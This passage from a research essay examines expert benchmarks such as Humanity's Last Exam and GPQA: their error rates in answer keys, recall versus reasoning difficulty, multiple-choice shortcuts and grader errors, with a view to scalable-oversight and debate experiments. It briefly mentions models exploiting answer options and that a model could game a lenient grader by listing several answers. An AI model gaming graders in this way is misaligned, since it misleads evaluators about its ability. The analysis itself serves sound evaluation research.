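For items that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and internal experts chose or assembled the final version. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 were uncertain because experts could not agree or reviewers lacked the necessary knowledge or sources. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so "uncertain" often means that nobody could settle the matter, not that the key is probably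 wrong.

Not all of the 1,143 revised items had wrong keys, either. Some had errors only in the written solution, which does not affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues' results suggest that the question or answer changed in roughly a quarter of the text-only items. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points on those items, from 14.4% to 52.5%, and by 9.95 points on all text-only items. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95 / 38.0 = 26% of the total. The figures for most of the other models give a similar share. Some of these changes were minor. In computer science, 95% of the defects in the questions were problems of notation or format.

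### Why the audits give different figures

One of two further estimates by physicists comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that check other models' reasoning. It closely reviewed 99 physics questions from HLE and found 16 with incorrect or unphysical answer keys. The researchers selected text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, regardless of whether models failed them.

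| Audit | Questions | What counts against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| HLE team, general sample | All subjects | Expert disagreement after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| HLE team, targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after several reviews | 18% |
| The same review | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer dissents | 25% |
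| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 multi-step physics questions | The key is incorrect or unphysical | 16% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 text-only physics questions | A wrong key, an ambiguity or a missing assumption | At least 43% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions in all subjects | The question or answer needed a change | About 26% |

Ansari and colleagues' figure is a minimum because it assumes that all 104 questions they did not review are sound. It also depends on the physicists' judgment of what a question may leave unstated. Yeadon and colleagues' figure would be higher under a similar definition. They dropped 11 other questions that were inconsistent, too vague or open to several defensible answers. For example, the answer key for one question about metal fatigue used a limit of ten million cycles, but one million is equally standard. Of the 79 questions they kept for their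 main experiment, 14 had needed a new answer. At least 25 of the 99 were therefore flawed in the broad sense, compared with 16 in the narrow one.

The subject also matters. A mathematician can often prove that an answer key is wrong, while a dispute about a medical answer may depend on which guideline or study to trust. The HLE team notes that physicians often disagree on complex questions, so part of the rate in biology and medicine may reflect disagreement in the field rather than carelessness by the question writers.

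The audits also examined the set at different stages. It had 3,000 questions in an early version of the paper and 2,500 later, and the organizers removed questions after a search audit and reports from readers. None of the audits supports an error rate as low as the few percent found in GPQA Diamond. For the whole set, 15% to about 26% seems reasonable. The lower figure covers answer keys that experts still reject after discussion, and the higher one covers any defect worth correcting.

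### When auditors rely on models

An audit can also introduce errors if it favours the answers that models give. For example, a set of 1,000 items might have 100 wrong keys, and models might agree on an answer other than the key for 150 items. If the models are right on 60 of these and share a misconception on the other 90, an auditor who always adopted the models' answer would correct 60 keys and spoil 90. The set would then have 130 wrong keys instead of 100, even though the models' scores would rise by 15 percentage points.

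Models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the items that Zhai and colleagues corrected, but this is weak evidence that the corrections are right. The model that proposed repairs could see earlier models' answers, and models will score higher on a repaired item if its new answer is one they commonly give. Zhai and colleagues also report that models' stated confidence fitted their accuracy better after the revision, but that would happen whenever a new key matched an answer that models already gave confidently. As a safeguard, human experts made the final decisions and did not treat agreement among models as proof.

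Many of the corrections look clearly right. In one HLE question, a patient has a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The revised answer is the midbrain, where that nerve originates.

A correction in computer science is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes the next word and a larger target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the target would accept the draft's proposals when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because a graphics processor uses different routines for the two computations and rounds the numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer who saw a few rejections when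 running this test may have written the question for that reason. The revision is right only if the question was about the theoretical rate rather than the rate on a real system.

Models can also give the same wrong answer as the key. FutureHouse disputed an HLE answer about how long a single-dose ampule of medicine can be used after opening. The keyed answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded from the pharmacy standard that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that staff should use an ampule immediately. AI research tools often gave the keyed answer, apparently because they had misread a presentation slide. An audit that examined only questions on which models' answers differed from the key would miss this kind of error.

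Some audits check answer keys only where models rarely or never match them, so they can miss wrong keys that models do match. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, researchers checked multiple-choice keys by hand only where at most one model had matched them, and found two errors in a high-school exam. Ansari and colleagues' review of HLE physics covered only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol always failed. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, but removing 86 questions that a model never solves from a set of 202 would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to about 82% on the remaining 116. The physicists may well have been right about all 86, but any questions on which the model had matched a wrong key stayed in the set and still counted in its favour.

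*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more careful audit of medical questions. A model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 612 answer keys. The questions consisted of 445 that had divided the four leading models, 107 that all twelve models in the study had failed, and a random sample of 60 that all twelve had solved. The researchers mixed the groups and hid the other models' answers, and the auditor chose its own answer before rating the key.

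The auditor flagged 125 questions. On 94 of the questions that no model solved, eight or more models had agreed on the same answer, and the auditor flagged 59 of these. In 45 cases its own answer matched the one the other models had given. The published counts imply that it flagged at most six of the 60 control questions, so it was not flagging at random. But this pattern would appear whether the keys were wrong or the auditor had learned the same misconceptions as the other models. Hiding the other models' answers from the auditor doesn't remove what it has in common with them from training. The researchers released the flagged questions for clinicians to review, which could distinguish the two explanations.

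In an oversight experiment, keys that follow models' beliefs would reward judges for accepting the mistakes that models share.

### Keeping wrong keys out

The simplest remedy is to have experts solve each question, without seeing the key, before the models try it. In the earlier table's example of 2,000 submissions, suppose that models solve 95% of the sound questions and, as in the GPQA example, that two experts must both match the key. If each expert solves a sound question 80% of the time and matches a wrong key 10% of the time, the share of wrong keys after the model-failure filter falls from 50% to 1.5%. If the wrong keys come from common misconceptions and each expert matches them half the time, the share falls only to 28%. An imperfect expert check leaves a much larger share of wrong keys in a set filtered by model failure than in an unfiltered set.

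Experts could do the same check after the filter for much less money, and the same questions would survive as long as the experts didn't know how the models had done. Two 15-minute checks on each of 13,000 questions take 6,500 hours, or $650,000 at $100 an hour, compared with $3.5 million to check all 70,000 attempts. Even $650,000 is more than HLE's whole prize fund. If experts check first, a writer can't profit from finding that models fail to match a wrong key. But if the writer later changes the question to defeat a model, the experts have to check it again.

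Question writers should be able to answer objections, since the HLE team's reviewers sometimes changed their minds for good reasons. To limit the influence of a confident writer, the organizers could ask for a source, a calculation or experimental data, and have a reviewer who has not spoken to the writer decide. If the only support is the writer's own experience, the answer may be right, but nobody else can verify it. Such a question may still be useful for comparing models, but an oversight experiment should leave it out. Zhai and colleagues' labels help with these decisions because they record why an item is uncertain and what kind of specialist could resolve it.

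The HLE team also announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version it will update with corrections and new questions. It wants researchers to move to this version once models reach the accuracy ceiling of the original, which would be about 85% if the 15.4% estimate is right. Regular revision lets a team fix errors that people like Yeadon and colleagues report, though scores from different versions are no longer directly comparable. Readers are most likely to check an answer key when a strong model disagrees with it, so their reports will tend to miss wrong answers that models also give. Each revision therefore also needs experts to solve a random sample of questions, including ones where models' answers already match the key.

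## Are the questions hard to recall or hard to reason through?

A question with a correct answer key can be hard for a capable non-expert for two reasons. It is recall-bound if the answer depends on a fact that few people know or can find, and reasoning-bound if the answer takes many correct steps even with the facts at hand. An experimenter can tell the two apart by supplying the missing facts, since this makes only recall-bound questions easy.

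### One question of each kind

An example of a recall-bound question is which metal the enzyme urease needs at its active site to break down urea: copper, iron, nickel or zinc. The answer is nickel, though zinc is a sensible guess because many enzymes use it for similar reactions. Someone who reads that urease contains two nickel ions can answer without further reasoning, and that fact is easy to look up, so the question would not resist search. A search-resistant version would need a fact that specialists learn in the lab, or one that appears in the literature under a name an outsider wouldn't think to search for.

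The reasoning-bound example is about flower color. A plant has purple flowers if it has at least one working copy of gene A and at least one of gene B, and white flowers otherwise. The two genes pass to offspring independently. A plant with one working and one broken copy of each gene fertilizes itself. A gardener picks two of its many white-flowered offspring at random and crosses them. What is the chance that a seedling from this cross has purple flowers: 0, 8/49, 18/49 or 9/16?

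Write a capital letter for a working copy and a small letter for a broken one. Of every 16 offspring, seven are white on average: one AAbb, two Aabb, one aaBB, two aaBb and one aabb. An AAbb plant always passes on A with b, and an Aabb plant does so half the time. A random white plant therefore passes on Ab with probability

1/7 + (2/7 × 1/2) = 2/7,

and by the same argument it passes on aB with probability 2/7. No white plant can pass on A and B together, so a purple seedling needs Ab from one parent and aB from the other. The chance is 2 × 2/7 × 2/7 = 8/49, or about 16%.

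The only outside fact the solver needs is that each parent passes on one copy of each gene at random. Someone who knows this can still wrongly answer 0 by assuming that white parents have white offspring. They can also wrongly answer 18/49, the chance that one parent has a working A and the other a working B, if they forget that either parent may pass on a broken copy.

Many exam questions are hard both to recall and to reason through. A chemist predicting the product of a synthesis has to know what each reagent does and also keep track of the molecule through every step.

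### Does failure by non-experts show that knowledge is missing?

The blog From the New World objects to companies, including Anthropic, presenting GPQA as a test of reasoning. It concludes that GPQA tests highly specific domain expertise by definition, because Rein and colleagues wanted questions that non-experts would fail.

The conclusion holds if "expertise" includes skill at long derivations, but not if it means only knowledge of facts. In the first case, the questions may still be hard to reason through. A non-expert who has never heard of urease and one who loses track of the flower problem are both recorded as answering wrongly. GPQA's rule counts only wrong answers, so it admits both kinds of question. The experts' right answers do not distinguish the two kinds either, because training in a field provides both facts and practice in using them.

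At least one question, however, seems hard to reason through. A reader with a PhD in organic chemistry suspected that most organic chemists with PhDs could not answer it without writing out all the possible products, and perhaps not even then. GPQA's records also suggest that reasoning is part of the difficulty, because expert validators sometimes conceded that they had made a mistake. Some of those mistakes may have been lapses of memory, but others were presumably errors in working through the question.

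### Gains from longer thinking

The main evidence that GPQA tests reasoning is that models improved sharply when they were trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared its first such model, o1, with GPT-4o on the Diamond set. GPT-4o scored 50.6% overall and o1 scored 77.3%, with gains that differed by field.

| Field | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
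|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

One reading is that physics questions are mostly hard to reason through and biology questions mostly hard to recall. That fits the subjects, but Diamond has only 19 biology questions, so a gain of 7.6 points is between one and two questions. The two models also differed in their training as well as in how long they thought.

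A cleaner comparison changes the effort setting of a single model. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for six models on GPQA. From low to high effort, o3-mini rose from 63.4% to 73.9% and GPT-5 from 79.2% to 82.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.1% to 79.5%, although high effort cost nearly 12 times as much across the whole test suite. A model on low effort still reasons, so these smaller gains do not show that the questions need little reasoning.

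The errors that remain today cannot show whether the questions are hard to recall or hard to reason through. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, so it misses about seven of the 198 questions. Recchia and colleagues marked the same number of Diamond questions as unreliable, so the remaining errors may come from faulty answer keys rather than from difficulty with recall or reasoning.

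### Thinking longer also helps models remember

Longer thinking also helps models recall facts, so gains from it are weak evidence that a question requires reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three models and asked them mostly simple factual questions, such as the year someone entered a hall of fame. Reasoning raised scores even though there was nothing to derive. Questions that the test's makers had labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not clearly benefit more than the rest, though there were few such questions.

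Part of the gain from reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

The facts that a model writes down while reasoning also help it recall others. With reasoning off, Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. It named the right one when the prompt included the list of earlier kings it had written with reasoning on, without the statement that revealed the answer. Meaningless text of similar length did not help.

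In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model has a fact but cannot produce it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as storing a fact if it could supply the fact, without thinking first, when shown the original passage up to where the fact appears. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions (which band first played at a given club, and at which club the band first played).

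GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 25–33%. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they did not recall directly. A person who has never read about a reagent cannot recover facts about it by thinking, so recall can make a question hard for a non-expert, and also for a model that has read the answer many times.

The effect can be small. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added a cue to think step by step to the prompts of reasoning models. One model's recall rose by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The cue did not help the models with mathematics, perhaps because they already reasoned well there.

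Li and colleagues found a related effect in science. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen's GPQA score rose from 35.3% to 39.5%, and Llama's from 28.1% to 36.2%. They then quizzed the models on the scientific facts that appeared in the trained versions' reasoning. The original Qwen model answered 72.3% correctly and the trained one 73.0%, so training had added few facts. Yet the original models did better with these facts in their prompts than with facts from their own reasoning. Practice in mathematics seems to have made the models better at recalling the relevant science.

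### Giving models the facts

Li and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the two kinds of difficulty. They had a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, work through each GPQA question. From its reasoning they extracted general statements, such as definitions and mechanisms, that did not mention the question or its answer. They then gave the small models each question with these statements in front of it. A manual check of the statements from 300 solutions found none that gave away the answer.

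| Model | No added facts | With DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained on mathematics and science solutions | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama, original | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained on mathematics and science solutions | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Including the facts in the prompt helped the original models more than training in reasoning did, and it also helped the trained models. Facts that the original models generated themselves made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from a longer prompt alone.

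These results support the idea that missing or inaccessible knowledge was a large obstacle for small models, but they do not show that GPQA is hard mainly because of recall. If a model guesses among four options whenever it cannot solve a question, a score of 54.5% means that it can solve only (54.5 − 25)/75 = 39% of the questions. By this estimate, the trained Qwen model could not solve most of the set even when given the facts. Some of those failures may be due to DeepSeek-R1, which could have supplied wrong or incomplete facts for problems it had not solved itself.

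The experiment can also err in the other direction, because someone has to choose the facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the right facts may narrow the search for a solution, whether or not the model already knew them. In the flower problem, a helper could state that a white plant never passes on working copies of both genes. This fact is true and general and doesn't give the answer, but working it out is much of the reasoning the problem requires.

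Searching a collection of texts supplies facts without that help. For *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 380 billion words from web pages, textbooks, papers and other sources, and removed passages that closely matched the test questions. For each question, the system retrieved the passages that seemed most relevant and gave them to the model.

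Both teams tested the same Llama model on the same 448 questions. Ten retrieved passages raised its score by 2.5 points, from 29.9% to 32.4%, while DeepSeek-R1's facts raised it by 15.4 points. The search may have missed the necessary facts, or the model may have failed to pick them out of long passages. In either case, a solver gains much more from facts selected by something that has already worked through the problem.

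Retrieval does not consistently help stronger models. It raised the score of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, from 58.1% to 63.1% on Diamond, a gain of about ten questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse with retrieval in all three fields, and its chemistry score fell from 50.8% to 45.4%. Han and colleagues found that web access hardly changed their search agents' scores on GPQA.

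A non-expert with a browser is in a similar position to the small Llama model. The necessary facts may all be online, but the person doesn't know which ones to look for. Such a question looks limited by recall if a specialist supplies the three relevant facts, but much harder if the person gets a textbook instead. Anyone who classifies questions by supplying facts therefore has to say who chose the facts and how.

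### Matched pairs and sorted questions

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, tried to separate the two kinds of difficulty without supplying anything. They built 144 pairs of short science problems that need the same steps but different facts. In one pair, both problems require recalling a formula, putting in the numbers and calculating, but one is about the pressure of a gas and the other about the acidity of a solution. They argue that if reasoning helps with the steps, a model that gains from it on one problem should also gain on the other.

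Abdaljalil and colleagues compared five reasoning models or settings with standard counterparts. In 69 cases, the reasoning version did better on at least one problem in a pair, and in 63 of these (91.3%) it did better on only one. They conclude that reasoning mostly helped models retrieve and apply facts.

But rare gains would look one-sided even if they had nothing to do with facts. Across the five comparisons there were 5 × 288 = 1,440 chances for a problem to improve, and 75 did, or 5.2%. If these gains had fallen at random, both problems would have improved in about

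720 × 0.052² ≈ 2

of the 720 pairs. About 97% of the pairs with a gain would then have been one-sided. The observed 91.3% is lower than that, and the six pairs in which both problems improved are three times as many as chance would give.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Every prompt included an instruction to think step by step, so models wrote out their reasoning even with the reasoning setting off. About 23% of the calls produced no valid response, and a limit on output length may have cut off longer reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini scored only 60.0% on MMLU's science questions, although Li and colleagues recorded at least 82% for it on a harder version of MMLU. The problems take only three to five steps, so they would reveal little about long derivations.

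Sorting existing questions by type is easier than writing matched pairs. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on expert labels and used it to sort 11 sets of biomedical questions, including GPQA's biology questions. The model classed 32.8% of all the questions as mainly testing reasoning. It agreed with the expert labels on 81% of a test sample, and a medical expert who labelled the same sample agreed with them on 79%.

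The models Thapa and colleagues tested did worse on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 68.9% on reasoning and 77.0% on knowledge. But when they prompted a small Llama model to work step by step, its score rose by 8.5 points on knowledge questions and only 4.7 on reasoning questions. This agrees with the other evidence that thinking helps recall, though it might also mean that some labels are wrong. A rule based only on the number of words in a question matched the expert labels 72% of the time. A doctor who recognizes the syndrome in a long case history may need just one remembered fact to name the treatment, even though the question looks like a reasoning problem.

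Li and colleagues started with 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks and kept 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini had answered incorrectly at low reasoning effort and correctly at high effort. Human reviewers checked a sample and attributed 90% of the low-effort errors to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The method still lets in some questions that depend on recall. A model that guesses at random among four options both times will answer wrongly and then correctly 0.75 × 0.25 = 19% of the time, and longer reasoning can also help a model recall a fact it missed at low effort.

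None of these methods gives a reliable percentage of GPQA questions that are hard because of recall rather than reasoning. The evidence fits a mixture, with reasoning probably mattering more in physics, and does not support the claim that the set tests only stored facts. Some questions in Humanity's Last Exam, such as the one about the rarest noble gas, are closer to pure trivia.

### What each kind asks of an overseer

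When a question is hard because the answer is hard to recall, the judge mainly needs to check a source. If a model answers that urease uses nickel and cites a paper, the judge has to confirm that the paper exists, is reliable and reports nickel in urease. A model arguing for zinc could quote a true sentence about carbonic anhydrase, a different enzyme that does use zinc. The judge can catch this by comparing the enzyme names, though this is harder when a field has several names for the same thing.

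No source gives the answer to the flower problem. A model's defense of 18/49 could begin with three correct steps: three in seven white plants have a working A, three in seven have a working B, and the chance of picking one of each is 18/49. It could then conclude that the seedling will be purple because the two parents have working copies of both genes between them. The judge has to notice that this last step fails because a parent may pass on its broken copy.

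It is also easy to make a mistake when checking a long derivation. Suppose a solution has ten steps, one of them wrong, and a judge assesses each step correctly 90% of the time. The judge will catch the wrong step 90% of the time, but will also object to at least one of the nine sound steps 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% of the time. A debate can make checking easier if the opponent names the faulty step, because the judge can then focus on it.

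Thapa and colleagues argue that doctors can verify facts with a search engine or a clinical reference work, but have no such external check for clinical reasoning. This is true of weighing one diagnosis against another, but some other reasoning questions can be checked externally. For example, a judge who can program could simulate a million crosses of white plants and see that about 16% of the seedlings are purple.

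When a question requires both facts and reasoning steps, checking only one is not enough. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) points out that a step in a model's solution can bring it closer to the final answer while relying on a false fact, and another step can state a true but irrelevant fact. Checking the facts still helps predict whether the answer is right. In one of Gekhman and colleagues' tests, 41.4% of attempts in which every recalled fact was correct led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but some of it remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

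The mix of recall-bound and reasoning-bound questions in a set can therefore change the result of an oversight experiment. Suppose that letting a model show the judge verified quotations raises accuracy from 50% to 90% on recall-bound questions, but only from 50% to 54% on reasoning-bound ones. The average gain would be 33 points in a set that is 80% recall-bound and 11 points in one that is 20% recall-bound. Two teams could test the same protocol on search-resistant questions and disagree about whether it is worth using because their sets had different mixes.

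Builders could estimate the mixture of recall and reasoning by testing people the way Li and colleagues tested models. For each question, a specialist would list the relevant facts. Three new non-experts would try the question with that list, and three others would try it with a list of true but irrelevant facts from the same field. The difference between the two groups' average scores would show how much having the facts reduces the set's difficulty. If the specialist spends 10 minutes on each question and each non-expert spends 20, a question takes 130 minutes of work. At $100 an hour, testing all of Diamond would cost about $43,000.

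## Should expert questions be multiple choice or free response?

GPQA's four options make marking trivial, but they also let someone who can't work out the answer guess, or perhaps rule out some of the alternatives. The wording of the wrong options can also reveal that they are wrong.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a solver knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions and guesses among *k* options on the rest. The score is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, so

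*p* = (score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Corrected for guessing, GPQA's non-experts score (34 − 25)/75 = 12% and its experts score (65 − 25)/75 = 53%. The correction widens the gap between the groups from 31 points to 41, and the experts now appear to know more than four times as many answers as the non-experts, rather than about twice as many.

The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. Non-experts who knew none of the answers but could always rule out one wrong option would score 33%, almost exactly GPQA's figure, and the formula would put their knowledge at 11%. The formula can also underestimate knowledge, because a good wrong option attracts people who half understand the question. If non-experts knew 20% of the answers, chose a tempting wrong option on 40% of the questions and guessed on the other 40%, they would score 30%, and the formula would put their knowledge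 at 7%.

Guessing also yields 25% only if the right answer can be in any position. The GPQA Diamond file always lists the right answer first, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants the options in that order. They picked the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other sets with shuffled options. The paper attributes the difference to positional bias. But because the first option was always correct on Diamond, 38.2% is also the participants' score, and the comparison can't show whether they had noticed the pattern or knew some of the science.

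### What the options give away

The simplest test for clues in the options is to show a model the options without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models this way on three question sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did better than a baseline that always picks the most common answer.

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions not used in training. The last column is corrected for guessing.

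| Set | Chance level | Score from options alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

Some of the clues are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro biology question, the right option is much longer than the other nine, and in a chemistry question, the right option is the only number without a unit. According to Chandak and colleagues, GPQA's builders took explicit measures against such clues. The training also matters, since without it the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options.

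A model can also do well without the question by inferring it from the answer choices, which takes some knowledge of the subject. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined models' reasoning and found that they often tried to do this. On school science questions, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose correctly and 9% when it didn't. On SuperGPQA, however, a few models that answered without reasoning scored about as well without the question as with it, so clues in the choices could account for much of their score.

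Models that can see the question may not use clues in the answer choices at all. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions chosen to expose such reliance and found none. The result is reassuring for commonsense questions and 2024 models, but less so for graduate science questions and models that reason at length.

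### How common are shortcuts and writing errors?

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to audit up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice sets, including SuperGPQA but not GPQA. It counted a question as having a shortcut only if strong models could answer it from the options alone, without inferring the original question. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, excluding questions the models had inferred cut the shortcut rate from 83% to 6%. The audit found shortcuts in 12% of MMLU questions and 31% of those in HellaSwag, a commonsense test with model-written options.

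Writing errors were much more common. The audit used 19 rules from education research, such as stating the question clearly and making every wrong option plausible. Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more. By that standard, more than 90% of the questions in seven of the 12 sets probably fail. Some of those questions may still be usable, because some of the rules are minor, such as sorting numerical options, and the models' verdicts agreed only moderately with people's.

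The errors seem to affect scores. On SuperGPQA, ten models averaged 45% on questions that broke at least two rules and 57% on the others, although harder subjects may also produce clumsier questions. Dropping the badly written questions from all 12 sets moved models by up to two places in the ranking, while dropping questions with shortcuts left the ranking unchanged.

Adding more wrong options can create errors. MMLU-Pro's builders had a model write extra options, raising the number per question from four to ten. The audit flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro's questions for having more than one right answer, compared with 10% in MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but one of the added "wrong" options is "does not change", which means the same thing.

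### Eliminating and checking

Even flawless options help a solver who has read the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots answered the same 150 questions about the news with five options and without any. They scored 86.9% with options and about 70.5% without. If they had guessed whenever they didn't know, the options would have raised 70.5% to

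70.5 + 29.5/5 = 76.4%.

More than ten points therefore came from something other than blind guessing. The gap between the two formats was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini, so the answer options helped the weaker model more.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) made the same kind of adjustment for 27 models on 15 question sets, including GPQA Diamond. On the questions that could be marked in both formats, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote a free answer. Some of that gap may exist because the program that checked free answers was strict about their form. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-response ability when models saw the options only after reasoning.

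Options also help solvers catch errors. The chemistry question with the missing unit asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without options, the model Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's change and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. That number isn't among the ten options, so a solver who can see them knows it is wrong. Chandak and colleagues report that models whose answer isn't listed try the question again or go through the options one at a time.

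*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) made elimination harder without writing new questions. It pooled all 20 options from five GPQA questions on one topic and asked models to match each question with its answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with extended reasoning off, fell from 88.7% to 81.2%, and gpt-oss-120b fell from 65.5% to 50.8%. In a control test on QuALITY, filling the pool with unrelated options did not lower scores, so the longer list alone was not the cause.

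Eltahir and colleagues call the whole loss "elimination credit", but part of it may come from fewer lucky guesses, since a blind guess among 20 options is right only 5% of the time. After correction for guessing, the two models' scores fall from 85% to 80% and from 54% to 48%. This correction may be too large, because a model can often tell which options belong to which question. The models' ranking hardly changed between the formats (rank correlation 0.94).

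### Answer matching

The alternative is to remove the options. In answer matching, a model sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model grades that answer against the key. Chandak and colleagues compared this with human grading. Two of them graded four models' answers to all 198 Diamond questions, using web search and calculators and spending about five minutes on each question.

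On the 126 questions specific enough to have one answer, models scored over 20% lower without answer options than with them, and the best model reached 60% without them. Guessing would raise that model's score to only 70%, so if it had scored 80% with options, guessing would explain only half of the 20-point difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would presumably do better.

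The models' ranking on Diamond also changed, with WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropping well down and smaller commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moving up. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because companies tune their commercial models for conversation, where nobody supplies options. The question format could therefore affect which model a researcher picks as a debater.

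To measure how well each method agreed with correct marking, they used Scott's π, which has the same form as the correction for guessing:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The first test used competition mathematics, where a program can check free responses. A grader with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 agreement with the program, while multiple-choice results reached 0.26. Most of the multiple-choice errors were questions that the model got right with options but could not answer without them. Graders needed the answer key to mark well. Even the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it.

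On GPQA Diamond, recent automated graders agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, while multiple-choice scoring agreed with human grading less well. The human graders marked answers against GPQA's key, so this result shows that the automated graders apply the key faithfully but does not test whether the key is right.

Marking free responses this way cost no more than marking multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to consider. The larger drawback is losing questions, since 36% of Diamond was unusable without the options. MMLU-Pro lost many questions in law, psychology and history, where several answers may be defensible. A question that asks for the most likely mechanism may have a clear answer only when the four candidates are listed.

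Even short numerical answers need a grading rule. Chandak and colleagues allowed a relative error of 1%. In the flower problem, where the key is 8/49, or about 0.1633, an answer of 0.163 would pass and "about 16%" would fail, although both solvers may have done the same derivation. For verbal answers, they accepted extra content as long as the response covered everything in the key. A model could try to exploit this by listing several answers, but they did not test that.

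### When the grader is wrong

Free response replaces lucky guesses with marking errors. If a grader rejects a share *a* of right answers and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones, a solver who gets a share *p* right will receive a score of

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose a free-response grader marks a fraction *a* of correct answers wrong and a fraction *b* of wrong answers right. Multiple choice with blind guessing among *k* options is the case where *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/*k*. If *a* and *b* are both 5%, someone who knows 12% of the answers scores 15.8% on free response, much closer to the truth than the 34% they would get with four options. But a model that knows 95% scores 90.5%, while four options would give it 96.3%. Free response is therefore most useful for measuring non-experts, and grader errors distort the scores of strong models the most. An experimenter who shuffles the options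 knows the chance level in advance, but has to measure a free-response grader's *a* and *b* by having people check a sample of its grades.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tested Omni-Judge, a grader specially trained for Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. After setting aside unsuitable problems, they had both Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini mark five models' answers to the other 4,181. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where neither the problem nor the answer key was at fault.

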